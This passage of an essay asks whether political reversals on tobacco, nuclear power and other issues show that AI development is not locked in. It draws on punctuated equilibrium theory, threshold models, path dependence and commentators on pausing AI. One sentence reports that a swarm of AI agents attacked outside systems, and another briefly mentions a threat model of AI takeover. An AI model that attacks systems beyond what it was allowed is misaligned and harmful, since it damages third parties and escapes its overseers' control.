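# Sudden political reversals as grounds for doubting that AI trajectories are locked in

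## What the argument from sudden reversals claims

The argument from sudden reversals is a reply to the view that politics can no longer stop or redirect the development of advanced artificial intelligence. People who hold that view cite the sums invested in AI, its military value, and the rivalry between the United States and China. But for decades governments tolerated or promoted cigarettes, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear test explosions, and those policies looked permanent until governments changed them, sometimes within a few years. Proponents of the argument conclude that present policy on AI may be no more permanent.

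In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, because other companies, and then authoritarian states, would build it anyway. A month later Upadhyaya (2026) wrote in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, though governments can still steer it.

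Amodei has since partly changed his position. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace", because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that summer. He proposes a modest slowdown in which companies would keep training models. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day, Lifland (2026) answered for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

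### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument from reversals can make a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the present stability of AI policy does not show that AI development is locked in, meaning that no feasible political decision could now stop or redirect it. The strong claim is that an abrupt turn against rapid AI development is likely. It is easy to mistake proof of the weak claim for proof of the strong one.

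One good precedent can be enough to support the weak claim. The inference that nobody can change a policy because it is stable and has rich defenders relies on a general rule, and one policy that had both and still collapsed disproves that rule. AI might still be locked in for some other reason. How strongly stability suggests lock-in depends on how often changeable policies also look stable. Suppose, for illustration, that a locked-in policy looks stable every year and a changeable one looks stable in nine years out of ten, with each year independent of the last. An observer starts at even odds and then sees three stable years, about as long as people have been publicly demanding a pause on AI. Their confidence in lock-in should rise only from 50 percent to about 58 percent. Punctuated equilibrium theory describes a pattern similar to the changeable policy in this example, in which policy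 stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in short bursts.

The strong claim requires a base rate: the share of policies that once looked as fixed as AI policy does now but were later reversed, and how soon that happened. A list of famous reversals isn't enough to estimate this rate, because it leaves out the industries that governments never restricted. The well-known cases are compatible with a reversal rate of 2 percent a year, which implies about a 10 percent chance of reversal within five years, but also with a rate of 10 percent a year, which implies about a 41 percent chance.

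### Political and physical lock-in

Even the weak claim has a limit, because a course of development might be impossible to change for two reasons. The people able to change it may be unwilling to, or unable to agree to, which is political lock-in, or it may stay the same whatever anyone decides, which is physical lock-in.

Relations between the United States and China are a clear case of political lock-in. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judged in 2026 that enforceable AI agreements are politically untenable for both countries "at present". The United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential models. Both governments have the means to restrain their companies but lack the will, or enough trust. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists obstacles of the same kind: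 competition, a reluctant US government and geopolitics.

Past political reversals provide little evidence about physical lock-in. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), copies sit on computers in many countries and no legislature can recall them. In every past reversal, people who had the power to restrict something finally used it, so the record cannot show what happens when nobody has that power.

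Amodei's January essay mixes a political claim with a technical one. His remark that authoritarian countries would simply keep going is about politics, and a precedent of hostile states reaching an agreement would count against it. He also writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from data and computing power, which is a technical claim that treaty precedents don't address.

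Political lock-in can also become physical lock-in without anyone noticing. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo proposes that the date to worry about is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before any visible milestone, such as the release of an AI that outperforms people at everything. A political reversal after that day would be real, but it would come too late to help.

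### Four levels of reversal

A policy reversal is a change in the direction of policy on an activity, for example from promoting it to restricting it. People use "reversal" for anything from a change of mood to the end of an industry, so comparing cases requires a scale. Holly Elmore, an organiser of the campaign group PauseAI US, gives AI examples for the first three levels in the June 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia*, but the fourth level needs an older case.

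1. **Public attention shifts.** Americans now rank danger from AI as more important than abortion or guns, Elmore writes, three years after experts told her that voters did not care about it.
2. **Officials change their stated position.** The White House AI and crypto czar said in 2025 "We've got to let the private sector cook"; in June 2026, by then out of office, he endorsed a call to stop AI development at once if the companies' own warnings are true.
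3. **A government adopts a binding rule.** In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its top two models.
4. **The activity itself changes and stays changed.** American utilities completed no nuclear plant begun after 1978 until 2023.

A case can stop progressing at any level. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic responded to the order by disabling both models worldwide. Elmore, writing a day after the order, called the result "a partial pause". Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the administration had lifted the restrictions by 30 June.

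Elmore's evidence for the second level is weaker than it seems. Her other example is Mitt Romney, who called extinction risk from AI the country's highest and most urgent priority. But Romney had also left office, and he had written an AI safety bill in 2024, so his statement was hardly a change of mind.

### The people who make the argument

Grace (2022) made an early version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, before a pause on AI had become a public demand. She was writing mainly for people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it as futile or extreme. She replies that restraint is ordinary, and lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries have held back, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and much of medicine. She notes that US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to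 the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She infers that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing them are "feebler than commonly thought". She adds that public opinion can shift quickly, as it did on the coronavirus in February 2020, so even one year of delay might give people time to change their minds and support a longer one.

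Grace also disputes the idea that rivals must race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. If AI is safe, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. The result changes if any building at all carries an even chance of destroying everything both players own. Building alone then returns −1 on average (half a chance of gaining 9, half a chance of losing 11), so a player whose rival holds back should hold back too. Against a rival who builds, however, building returns −6 and holding back returns −10, so the player should build. Racing and restraint are therefore both stable, and on her payoffs this is true whenever the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent.

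Grace says plainly that the numbers are made up, so readers shouldn't treat the thresholds as estimates. The model still gives the weak claim some support by showing that a race that looks immovable may be one of two stable outcomes, and that a change in what each side expects of the other could tip it into restraint. It can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Grace tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow AI are a good idea, but her main point is that people should think about it.

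Ten months later Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, developed one of Grace's examples. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. On Heninger's account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then only a few years old, kept tightening its rules until new plants were unprofitable. Nothing terrible followed, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger is answering writers who think that a long halt to AI would end in catastrophe or need a global police state. He claims only that a "boring future", in which regulation stifles a single field, is plausible and more likely than dystopia. He does not claim that a halt is likely, and he adds that effective bans require concerted effort.

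Nuclear power is the best precedent in either essay for stopping a large industry. Heninger attributes the industry's decline almost entirely to regulation, but high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt it in those years. The change was also gradual, because the regulator tightened its rules year after year. Many of the other examples are not reversals. Human cloning, for instance, never became an industry that could be shut down. These examples show that societies can reject a lucrative technology early, which is easier than giving it up once it is established.

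Heninger also acknowledges that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing the spread of one that exists, and that a finished AI system spreads easily because it is software. But he argues that training a leading model takes large amounts of expensive computing power, which governments can track, and that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the hardware supply chain. His precedents therefore bear on models that nobody has built yet and are little help with models already in circulation.

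Elmore argues that pausing AI will "very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable", and she bases this on how people remember political change. She recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000, and says most of them have since forgotten that they objected. She thinks people remember where they stood relative to others (for example, "more progressive than most") and apply that to today's standards. Hardly anyone remembers that the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society treats as thinkable, has moved, so its present limits always look permanent.

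That is a rallying cry more than a forecast, and Elmore grants that an international treaty is a long way off. If she is right about memory, people trust their sense of what is politically impossible too much, which supports the weak claim. It does little for the strong claim, because people also forget the causes that seemed to be winning and then faded, and a complete record would include those too.

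Same-sex marriage is an awkward model for stopping an industry. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015, fifteen years after the consensus Elmore remembers, couples could marry across the country almost at once. No company lost its main source of revenue, and no foreign rival gained an advantage. A halt to AI development would take income from some of the richest firms in the world, and it would need inspectors for as long as it lasted. A single ruling can take a change of opinion on a moral question from the first level to the fourth, but an industry has money to spend on resisting at every level and can keep resisting after the law has passed.

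The boldest prediction is from Chris McGuire, who does not want a pause and is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. His 2026 paper *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts flatly that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He bases this on current trends rather than past reversals. The capabilities of leading models have been doubling about every four months, and he calculates that the best models will be 250 times more capable by election day. He expects lost jobs and other disruptions to affect voters personally by then. AI is already unpopular, with 26 percent of voters feeling positive about it and 46 percent negative.

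McGuire also reports that AI does not appear in Gallup's latest tracking of the issues Americans consider most important. This is in tension with Elmore's claim that Americans rank AI above abortion and guns. Surveys that offer a list of issues can give very different results from surveys that let people name their own, and neither kind directly measures salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act.

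McGuire expects a turn towards regulation. He calls near-zero federal regulation "politically unsustainable" and says the same of "a draconian pause". He wants the government to test models before release and the United States to keep as long a lead over China as it can, which is far from a turn against rapid development. He worries that Congress will wait too long and then legislate hastily after a crisis, with rules that protect Americans too little and still damage the industry.

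## Why policies that look fixed can change in bursts

McGuire's worry that Congress will wait too long and then legislate in a hurry fits a pattern that political scientists have studied since the early 1990s. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out punctuated equilibrium theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They took the name from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued in 1972 that most species appear abruptly in the fossil record and then hardly change until they die out. Earlier political scientists had mostly explained either why policy stays the same or why it is sometimes overturned, and Baumgartner and Jones wanted one theory to explain both.

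Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic give a German example in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*. A 1913 citizenship law tied nationality to descent and outlasted the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the Bonn Republic with only small adjustments. In May 1999 parliament replaced it with a law that let children born and raised in Germany become citizens whatever their parents' origins.

The theory applies directly to rich industries. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their 1991 book proposal, Baumgartner and Jones said the book would show how powerful economic interests "can be defeated", with cases that included nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco.

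### How a policy monopoly holds and how it breaks

A policy monopoly is a small set of officials and interests that controls an issue and the accepted way of describing it. It depends on a policy image, the shared ideas about what the policy is for, and a venue, the institution with authority to decide. If everyone describes pesticides as a way to end malaria, and the agriculture department decides how to use them, critics have few persuasive arguments and no other institution to appeal to. Insiders can dismiss these critics as uninformed or irresponsible.

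While the monopoly holds, negative feedback damps change, because a push in one direction provokes a push back. If a regulator favours business too much, consumers organise and support a rival candidate, and politicians correct the regulator just enough to calm them. Each small concession reduces the pressure for a larger one, so policy stays within a narrow range.

With positive feedback, each change makes the next more likely. People start to notice a side of the issue that the accepted image left out. The image worsens, which gives a rival committee, court or agency a reason to claim part of the issue. Its inquiries produce more bad news, which attracts more institutions. Opponents add to this by looking for any venue that will hear them, which political scientists call venue shopping.

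In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones explain why policies can change in bursts without anyone learning a new fact. People can attend to only a few aspects of a complicated question at once. Suppose a legislator rates nuclear power at +5 for cheap electricity and −8 for the risk of accidents. If electricity gets nine-tenths of the legislator's attention and accidents get one-tenth, the overall score is +3.7. If accidents come to get six-tenths, the score falls to −2.8, and the legislator moves from support to opposition without changing either rating.

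People also copy one another. Politicians prefer to work on bills that might pass, and a bill's chances depend on how many others work on it. Say a bill is worth ten units to each supporter and campaigning for it uses up one unit. Campaigning is worthwhile only if the bill has more than a 10 percent chance of passing. If every supporter puts the chance at 5 percent, nobody campaigns and the bill dies. If something persuades them all that the others are about to join, they may put it at 30 percent, and they all campaign. The trigger is often a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or shock that draws public and official attention to a problem. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of the 1999 school shooting in Littleton, Colorado, which roused supporters of gun control and for a time silenced many opponents.

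### American nuclear power, 1946 to 1978

Civilian nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's most fully developed case. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the field under one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and one committee of Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Power Magazine, a trade journal, calls the arrangement an "atomic autocracy". In 1951 the Senate gave three Joint Committee members seats on its appropriations committee for all atomic matters, so the people who made nuclear policy also helped to fund it. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and told the commission to promote the industry as well as license it. The commission remained the main federal agency for nuclear safety until 1975, according to an official history (Walker 1997).

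In the mid-1950s, nuclear power's favorable public image suited the institutions that controlled it, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Americans associated reactors with scientific progress and expected electricity "too cheap to meter." Doubts grew in the late 1960s, when some of the commission's own scientists questioned its standards for radiation and emergency reactor cooling. Opponents then found other venues. In 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, ordered the commission to make its own assessment of each plant's environmental effects. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety. In 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. A year later Congress abolished the Joint Committee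 and divided its work among several other committees. In a 1991 article on the case, Baumgartner and Jones traced how the issue reached each of these venues and concluded that image and venue together can destroy a policy subsystem as rapidly as they create one.

Figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show how abruptly new orders stopped.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at year's end |
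|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

American utilities ordered 108 reactors in the three years from 1972 to 1974, 13 in the next four years, and none from 1979 to 2003. They eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 they had ever ordered. Orders collapsed four years before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse, although people often blame it. It may have kept orders from recovering.

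The regulator tightened its rules year by year, as Heninger describes, yet orders fell by six-sevenths between 1974 and 1975. An abrupt result from gradual pressure fits the theory, but it would also fit if utilities had simply run out of money. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* lists lower forecasts of electricity demand, trouble in financing construction, state certification and competition from coal among the industry's problems in the early 1970s. Political and financial causes are hard to separate because stricter rules lengthen construction, which adds to the interest utilities pay. The American record alone isn't enough to determine how much of the collapse was political.

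In 1974, the year before American orders collapsed, the French government launched a huge programme to build reactors, and it carried on despite large protests. Public hostility was therefore not enough to stop an industry. French opponents faced a centralised state with few courts or committees willing to take up their case, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's emphasis on venues. But France also had little coal or oil of its own and a state-owned utility that could borrow cheaply, so the comparison does not rule out an economic explanation either.

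The table also shows how much an industry can grow after a reversal. The building of new plants reached the fourth level on the four-level scale, but the number of operable American reactors still nearly doubled between 1975 and 1990 as utilities finished the ones they had begun. Nuclear output more than tripled. An equivalent reversal on AI might stop companies from training new models while the use of existing ones keeps growing for years.

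### Limited attention and friction

Jones and Baumgartner later moved from particular monopolies to a general account of how governments handle information, set out mainly in their book *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Governments receive far more warnings than their leaders can consider. Departments can deal with many routine matters at the same time, but a president, cabinet or legislature can take up only a few large ones. These leaders neglect most problems and then over-correct when one finally gets their attention. Jones and Baumgartner add institutional friction, the difficulty of getting a decision through the rules. In the United States, for example, a law ordinarily needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president.

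Suppose that pressure for regulation rises by one unit a year, but friction keeps policy from moving until the gap between the two reaches ten units. For nine years policy stays still, and an observer could reasonably describe it as fixed. In the tenth year the gap reaches ten, policy jumps by ten units, and the gap starts growing again from zero.

Policy moved by an average of one unit a year over the decade, but it didn't move by one unit in any single year. The jump in the tenth year needed no special shock, since the pressure added that year was the same as in each of the other nine.

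Real pressure does not rise so steadily. In *Are Political Systems Poised between the "Order" of Friction and the "Chaos" of Urgency?*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006) ran a computer simulation in which random signals arrive over a million periods. A signal that clears the threshold gets a full response. A weaker one gets a partial response, and the unanswered part carries over to the next period. Signals can also point the other way and cancel what has built up, so a problem may "blow over". With any appreciable friction, the simulation produced a great many tiny changes, some large ones and very few moderate ones.

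Cancellation can delay or prevent a reversal. In the example above, suppose good news in the eighth year takes five units off the gap instead of adding one. The gap falls from seven to two, and the jump comes in year 16 instead of year 10. If good news comes often enough, there is no jump at all, so friction makes sudden change after a long calm possible but not certain.

### The evidence from budgets

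Government budgets can be used to test the theory because they record thousands of decisions in comparable numbers. If each year's change in a budget were the sum of many small, independent adjustments, those adjustments would mostly offset each other. By the central limit theorem, the yearly changes would then follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. Moderate changes would be common and very large ones almost unknown. Quarterly changes in American economic output from 1947 to 2005 do look like this.

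Kurtosis measures how far a distribution departs from the shape of a normal distribution. To calculate it, researchers raise each observation's distance from the average to the fourth power, take the mean, and divide by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives large distances far more weight than small ones, so kurtosis is high when most observations cluster near the average and a few lie very far away. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Because a single extreme observation can distort kurtosis, researchers often prefer a more stable version called L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a normal distribution.

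*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined budgets from Europe and North America. A 2006 forerunner by Jones and colleagues describes budget data for the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark. The data cover 60 US spending categories from 1947 to 2005 and seven French ministries from 1868 to 2004. The 2006 paper also covers the budgets of the 50 US states, 265 Danish municipalities and 1,130 Texas school districts.

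None of the budgets followed a bell curve. L-kurtosis, which is higher when extreme changes are more common, averaged 0.46 for national governments and 0.35 for local ones, several times the figure for a bell curve. The large changes roughly followed a power law, meaning they became only slowly rarer as they grew in size. For American federal programmes, an increase twice as large was about half as common. On a bell curve, a rise of at least four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than a rise of at least two. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems.

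Friction explains only part of this. In the simulation, friction produced big jumps, but fewer huge ones than real budgets contain. Jones and colleagues infer that a sense of urgency must spread among decision-makers, as panics do in markets, though they say they cannot directly confirm it.

Other research supports the role of friction. Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared institutions in the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that kurtosis rose with how hard it was to make a decision. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) used simulations to show that actual budgets fit a model of uneven attention, not one of steady, small adjustment.

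There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. A histogram of changes discards their order, so shuffling the years would not change its kurtosis. It can show that big changes are more common than a bell curve allows, but not that they followed a long calm. Pooling budgets can also create the pattern. Combining a stable pensions budget with a volatile disaster-relief budget produces a tall peak and long tails even if changes in each follow a bell curve. Workman (2024) reports much recent debate about whether L-kurtosis measures what the theory describes.

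### Opposition that nobody can see

A government may also look secure because its opponents keep quiet. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, gives the classic model. In one example, each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

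If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. The two crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would see a mass uprising in the first and a lone vandal in the second, and would probably draw opposite conclusions about the public mood.

The example relies on perfectly evenly spaced thresholds, which no real crowd has, but Granovetter found similar behaviour with a more realistic spread. He modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, and varied how widely they differ. As the standard deviation rises to about 12, the number of rioters gradually increases to six. A tiny further increase in the standard deviation takes the number of rioters to nearly 100, even though the average threshold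 is still 25.

The economist Timur Kuran applied this reasoning to the fall of communism in *Now Out of Never* (1991). He argued that people in Eastern Europe practised preference falsification, publicly supporting governments they privately disliked because open dissent was dangerous. Each person would switch once enough others had, but nobody knew anyone else's threshold. As crowds grew in 1989, dissent became safer, which brought out people with higher thresholds. The revolutions surprised governments, dissidents and foreign experts because they couldn't see what people privately thought.

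Kuran cites a survey that the Allensbach Institute carried out in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Asked whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, 5 percent of respondents said yes, 18 percent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them. Kuran adds that such events soon look inevitable, because afterwards everyone has a reason to remember opposing the old order.

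In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a minority could change a group's established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired players at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Players earned money if they gave it the same name and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Confederates failed to change the convention when they made up less than about 25 percent of the group. They succeeded at or above that share, and in some cases one more confederate seems to have been enough to change the outcome.

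The 25 percent threshold won't necessarily hold in politics. The players had no attachment to the names, earned nothing extra from the old one, and faced no organised resistance. Someone who makes a living from the existing arrangement would be harder to convert than a player who has used a name for a photograph for ten minutes. The researchers' model also implies that the critical share rises when people remember more of their past encounters. The experiment still supports the general idea that a minority can fail completely at one size and win at a slightly larger one.

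Ordinary citizens in democracies can criticise AI at no risk, and by McGuire's figures many already do, so rapid AI development does not face large hidden public opposition of the kind that existed in East Germany. Kuran's mechanism applies better to officials and people in the industry, who may lose their careers if they dissent. Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 could have made it less risky for them to speak up. Voters may be hiding, perhaps even from themselves, how much they would do about their opinion if they thought others would act too.

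### How little stillness reveals

All of these models describe systems that can change suddenly with little warning. Before the change, a locked-in policy would look the same as one of these systems, so three stable years are weak evidence of lock-in.

A longer calm is strong evidence of lock-in only if changeable policies would have moved by then. In the example with a threshold of ten units, an observer who arrives at a random point in the ten-year cycle has only a 10 percent chance of seeing nine years in a row without change. Someone who knew the threshold and began at even odds should therefore be 91 percent confident of lock-in after nine such years. If the threshold were 50 instead, the same nine years would justify only 55 percent confidence. Nobody knows the threshold for AI policy, and the two sides disagree about whether a changeable policy would have moved in the time observed.

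A policy can stay the same for a long time because hardly anyone wants to change it, or because good news keeps offsetting bad news. Hopeful campaigners can therefore make the opposite mistake of taking a long calm as a sign that pressure is building and a sudden change is due.

Evidence about the pressure on a policy would be more useful than evidence about the policy itself. In the nuclear case, some of it was visible early. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came four years before orders collapsed, and utilities cancelled seven orders in 1972. By then the industry's critics had taken their case to the courts, and the commission no longer had sole charge of the issue. Such signs are of some use, but we can't yet use them to estimate the probability of a large policy change, because nobody has counted how often similar openings appear and then close without one.

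### Objections to the theory

Critics complain that punctuated equilibrium describes change without explaining it. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, compares it with the original theory of Eldredge and Gould. Gould insisted that their theory was about patterns in the history of life and proposed no new cause of evolution. Shockley thinks the political version is the same kind of theory and that advocates have only an incidental role in it. That seems somewhat unfair to Baumgartner and Jones, who do offer copying and shifts of attention as causes. But the process starts when a neglected side of an issue comes to attract attention, and they concede that how this happens is "currently ill-understood".

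The theory therefore cannot predict when AI policy will change, just as nobody could have used it in 1965 to predict that reactor orders would collapse in 1975. This does not undermine the weak claim, but it is a serious problem for the strong one, and for anyone who believes that a change must come within a few years to be useful.

Baumgartner and Jones's *Agendas and Instability* cannot supply the missing base rate either, because it draws on only a handful of issues, several of which are known for dramatic reversals. The budget studies avoid this problem by including every category of spending. But budgets are easier to change than industries. A legislature can double a programme's funding with one vote and halve it the next year, while a ban on a technology creates losers who are determined to fight it.

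Defenders can answer that the pattern also appears outside budgets. Beyer and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Jones, Sulkin and Larsen of 15 American data sets, including stock returns, elections, congressional hearings, laws and budgets. All showed bursts, which became more severe as collective action became harder. If that holds for restrictions on AI, which would be very hard to agree on, we should expect a longer calm and then a larger jump. However, most of these data sets record what governments attended to or decided, not whether an industry then changed what it did, so they provide little evidence about the fourth level of reversal.

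The most practically important objection is that bursts can move policy in any direction. A burst created the nuclear monopoly in the first place. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish waves of enthusiasm, in which governments build institutions to promote something new, from waves of criticism, in which they dismantle those institutions. In 1957, a wave of enthusiasm for pesticides led the US government to spray almost the entire South to try to eradicate the fire ant.

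Bursts can also weaken existing rules. *An analysis of the decline in EU climate leadership* (Shuxuan, Othman and Annuar, 2026) uses the theory to explain why the European Union has stalled on climate policy and loosened some of its targets since 2009. It also describes how the 2022 energy crisis pushed Germany from a policy centred on cutting emissions towards one that gave equal weight to security and price. Most of the national governments in the 2006 study made very large budget increases more often than very large cuts.

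The attention model can predict the direction of a change when an issue has one dominant image. The neglected considerations then mostly contradict that image, so a shift of attention is likely to hurt whoever benefits from it. Nuclear reactors had an almost wholly favourable image in 1955, so attention could only move towards their faults. AI's dangers, by contrast, are already prominent and its public image is poor, yet development continues with little federal regulation in the United States. This suggests that something other than a flattering image is holding policy in place, perhaps rivalry with China or the difficulty of agreeing on a law.

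Rivalry could also set off a burst of policy change. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year, a frightened US Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund scientific education. A sudden Chinese lead in AI could draw Washington's attention as quickly as a serious accident would, and would probably lead to more money for faster development.

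## The case that AI development is locked in anyway

Someone can accept that policies change in bursts and still believe that nobody can now stop or redirect AI. In the friction model, pressure for change builds up while policy stays the same. Scholars of path dependence describe another kind of stability, in which each step makes the next more attractive and turning back more difficult. If AI development works like that, every year without a reversal makes a reversal harder.

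### How an early lead becomes hard to undo

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose once. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

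Suppose each user chooses between two technologies, A and B. They get 10 units of benefit from the one that suits them and 5 from the other, plus 2 units for every earlier user of the one they choose. The first arrivals follow their own tastes. Once A is three users ahead, a newcomer who prefers B gains 6 units from A's larger following and loses only 5 from the worse fit, so that newcomer and everyone after them chooses A. On average, it takes nine arrivals for one technology to win, but there is a one in four chance that the first three users share the same taste and one technology wins after only three.

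When A first gets three ahead, a government could win back B's natural users by paying each of them slightly more than 1 unit. By the time A is 20 ahead, the payment must exceed 35 units, and at 100 ahead it must exceed 195. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, points out that small taxes and subsidies stop having any effect once one technology has won. A very large subsidy can still work, but it may drive out the formerly dominant technology. So even in this model, an abrupt late reversal is possible.

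Users in the model look only at what they would get today. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that real buyers can look ahead, and that whoever owns the better technology can profit by paying people to adopt it early. Their main example is home video, where Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which had twice the recording time, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

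That is good evidence that a head start does not always last. But this kind of correction depends on somebody being able to make money from it, and politics offers fewer such rewards. The political scientist Paul Pierson develops this point in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Unhappy citizens can't buy elsewhere as customers can, and usually need many others to act too. Governments write rules that are hard to repeal, partly to bind their successors, and groups with power can use it to get more. Politicians also suffer the political damage from a change immediately, while the benefits may arrive under a successor. Pierson recalls that in 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

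Pierson concedes that governments can sometimes make everyone switch together, as Britain did with metric measurements, but he thinks they rarely manage it when switching is expensive.

Both writers describe political lock-in, since people could still turn back if they agreed to accept the losses. Pierson's account also complicates Baumgartner and Jones's, described in the previous section. They use positive feedback to explain how critics bring down a policy monopoly, but the same kind of process can strengthen a monopoly if its supporters gain from each step. Whether a reversal on AI becomes more or less likely over time therefore depends on whether the pressure to change course grows faster than the difficulty of doing so.

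### Those who welcome the course and those who fear it

The most confident statement of lock-in comes from people who want AI to take over human work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace workers entirely will "inevitably be created" because it will be so much more useful than tools that only assist them. They see one real choice, whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, in a passage reproduced in the blog essay *Water Above the Ocean*. People may put barriers in the stream's way, but these "will only delay the inevitable".

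This is nearly the opposite of Arthur's theory, although people describe both as lock-in. In Arthur's model, chance decides which technology wins, and a small push at the start could have changed the result. The Mechanize founders think technological development leads to the same outcome whatever route it takes. They cannot use path dependence to support that, because it implies that history could have gone differently.

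Despite the imagery of the stream and the valley, their claim is also mostly political, because it predicts what people will choose. They expect that somebody will always find automation too useful to refuse, and they have a business interest in that prediction. *Water Above the Ocean* shares some of their determinism but not their cheerfulness, arguing that citizens whose labour governments no longer need would have no guarantee of good lives.

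Eliezer Yudkowsky dreads the course he expects AI development to take. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of making powerful AI safe, or even try very hard. Since "survival is unattainable", he proposed that people aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by the odds of survival. Roughly speaking, a project that doubled the odds earned one unit of dignity, even if it only raised the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

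The post's scoring rule gives everyone a reason to keep trying at any odds, though people often read the post as a declaration that nothing can be done. Soon afterwards, in March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs, which only governments could impose. MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Its researchers have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would set cautious limits on AI development because nobody knows where the catastrophic thresholds are.

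The best-known pessimist does not believe in lock-in as strictly as the Mechanize founders do. He thinks disaster is very likely if development continues and doubts that governments will stop it, but he still asks them to because he thinks they could.

### Five arguments specific to AI

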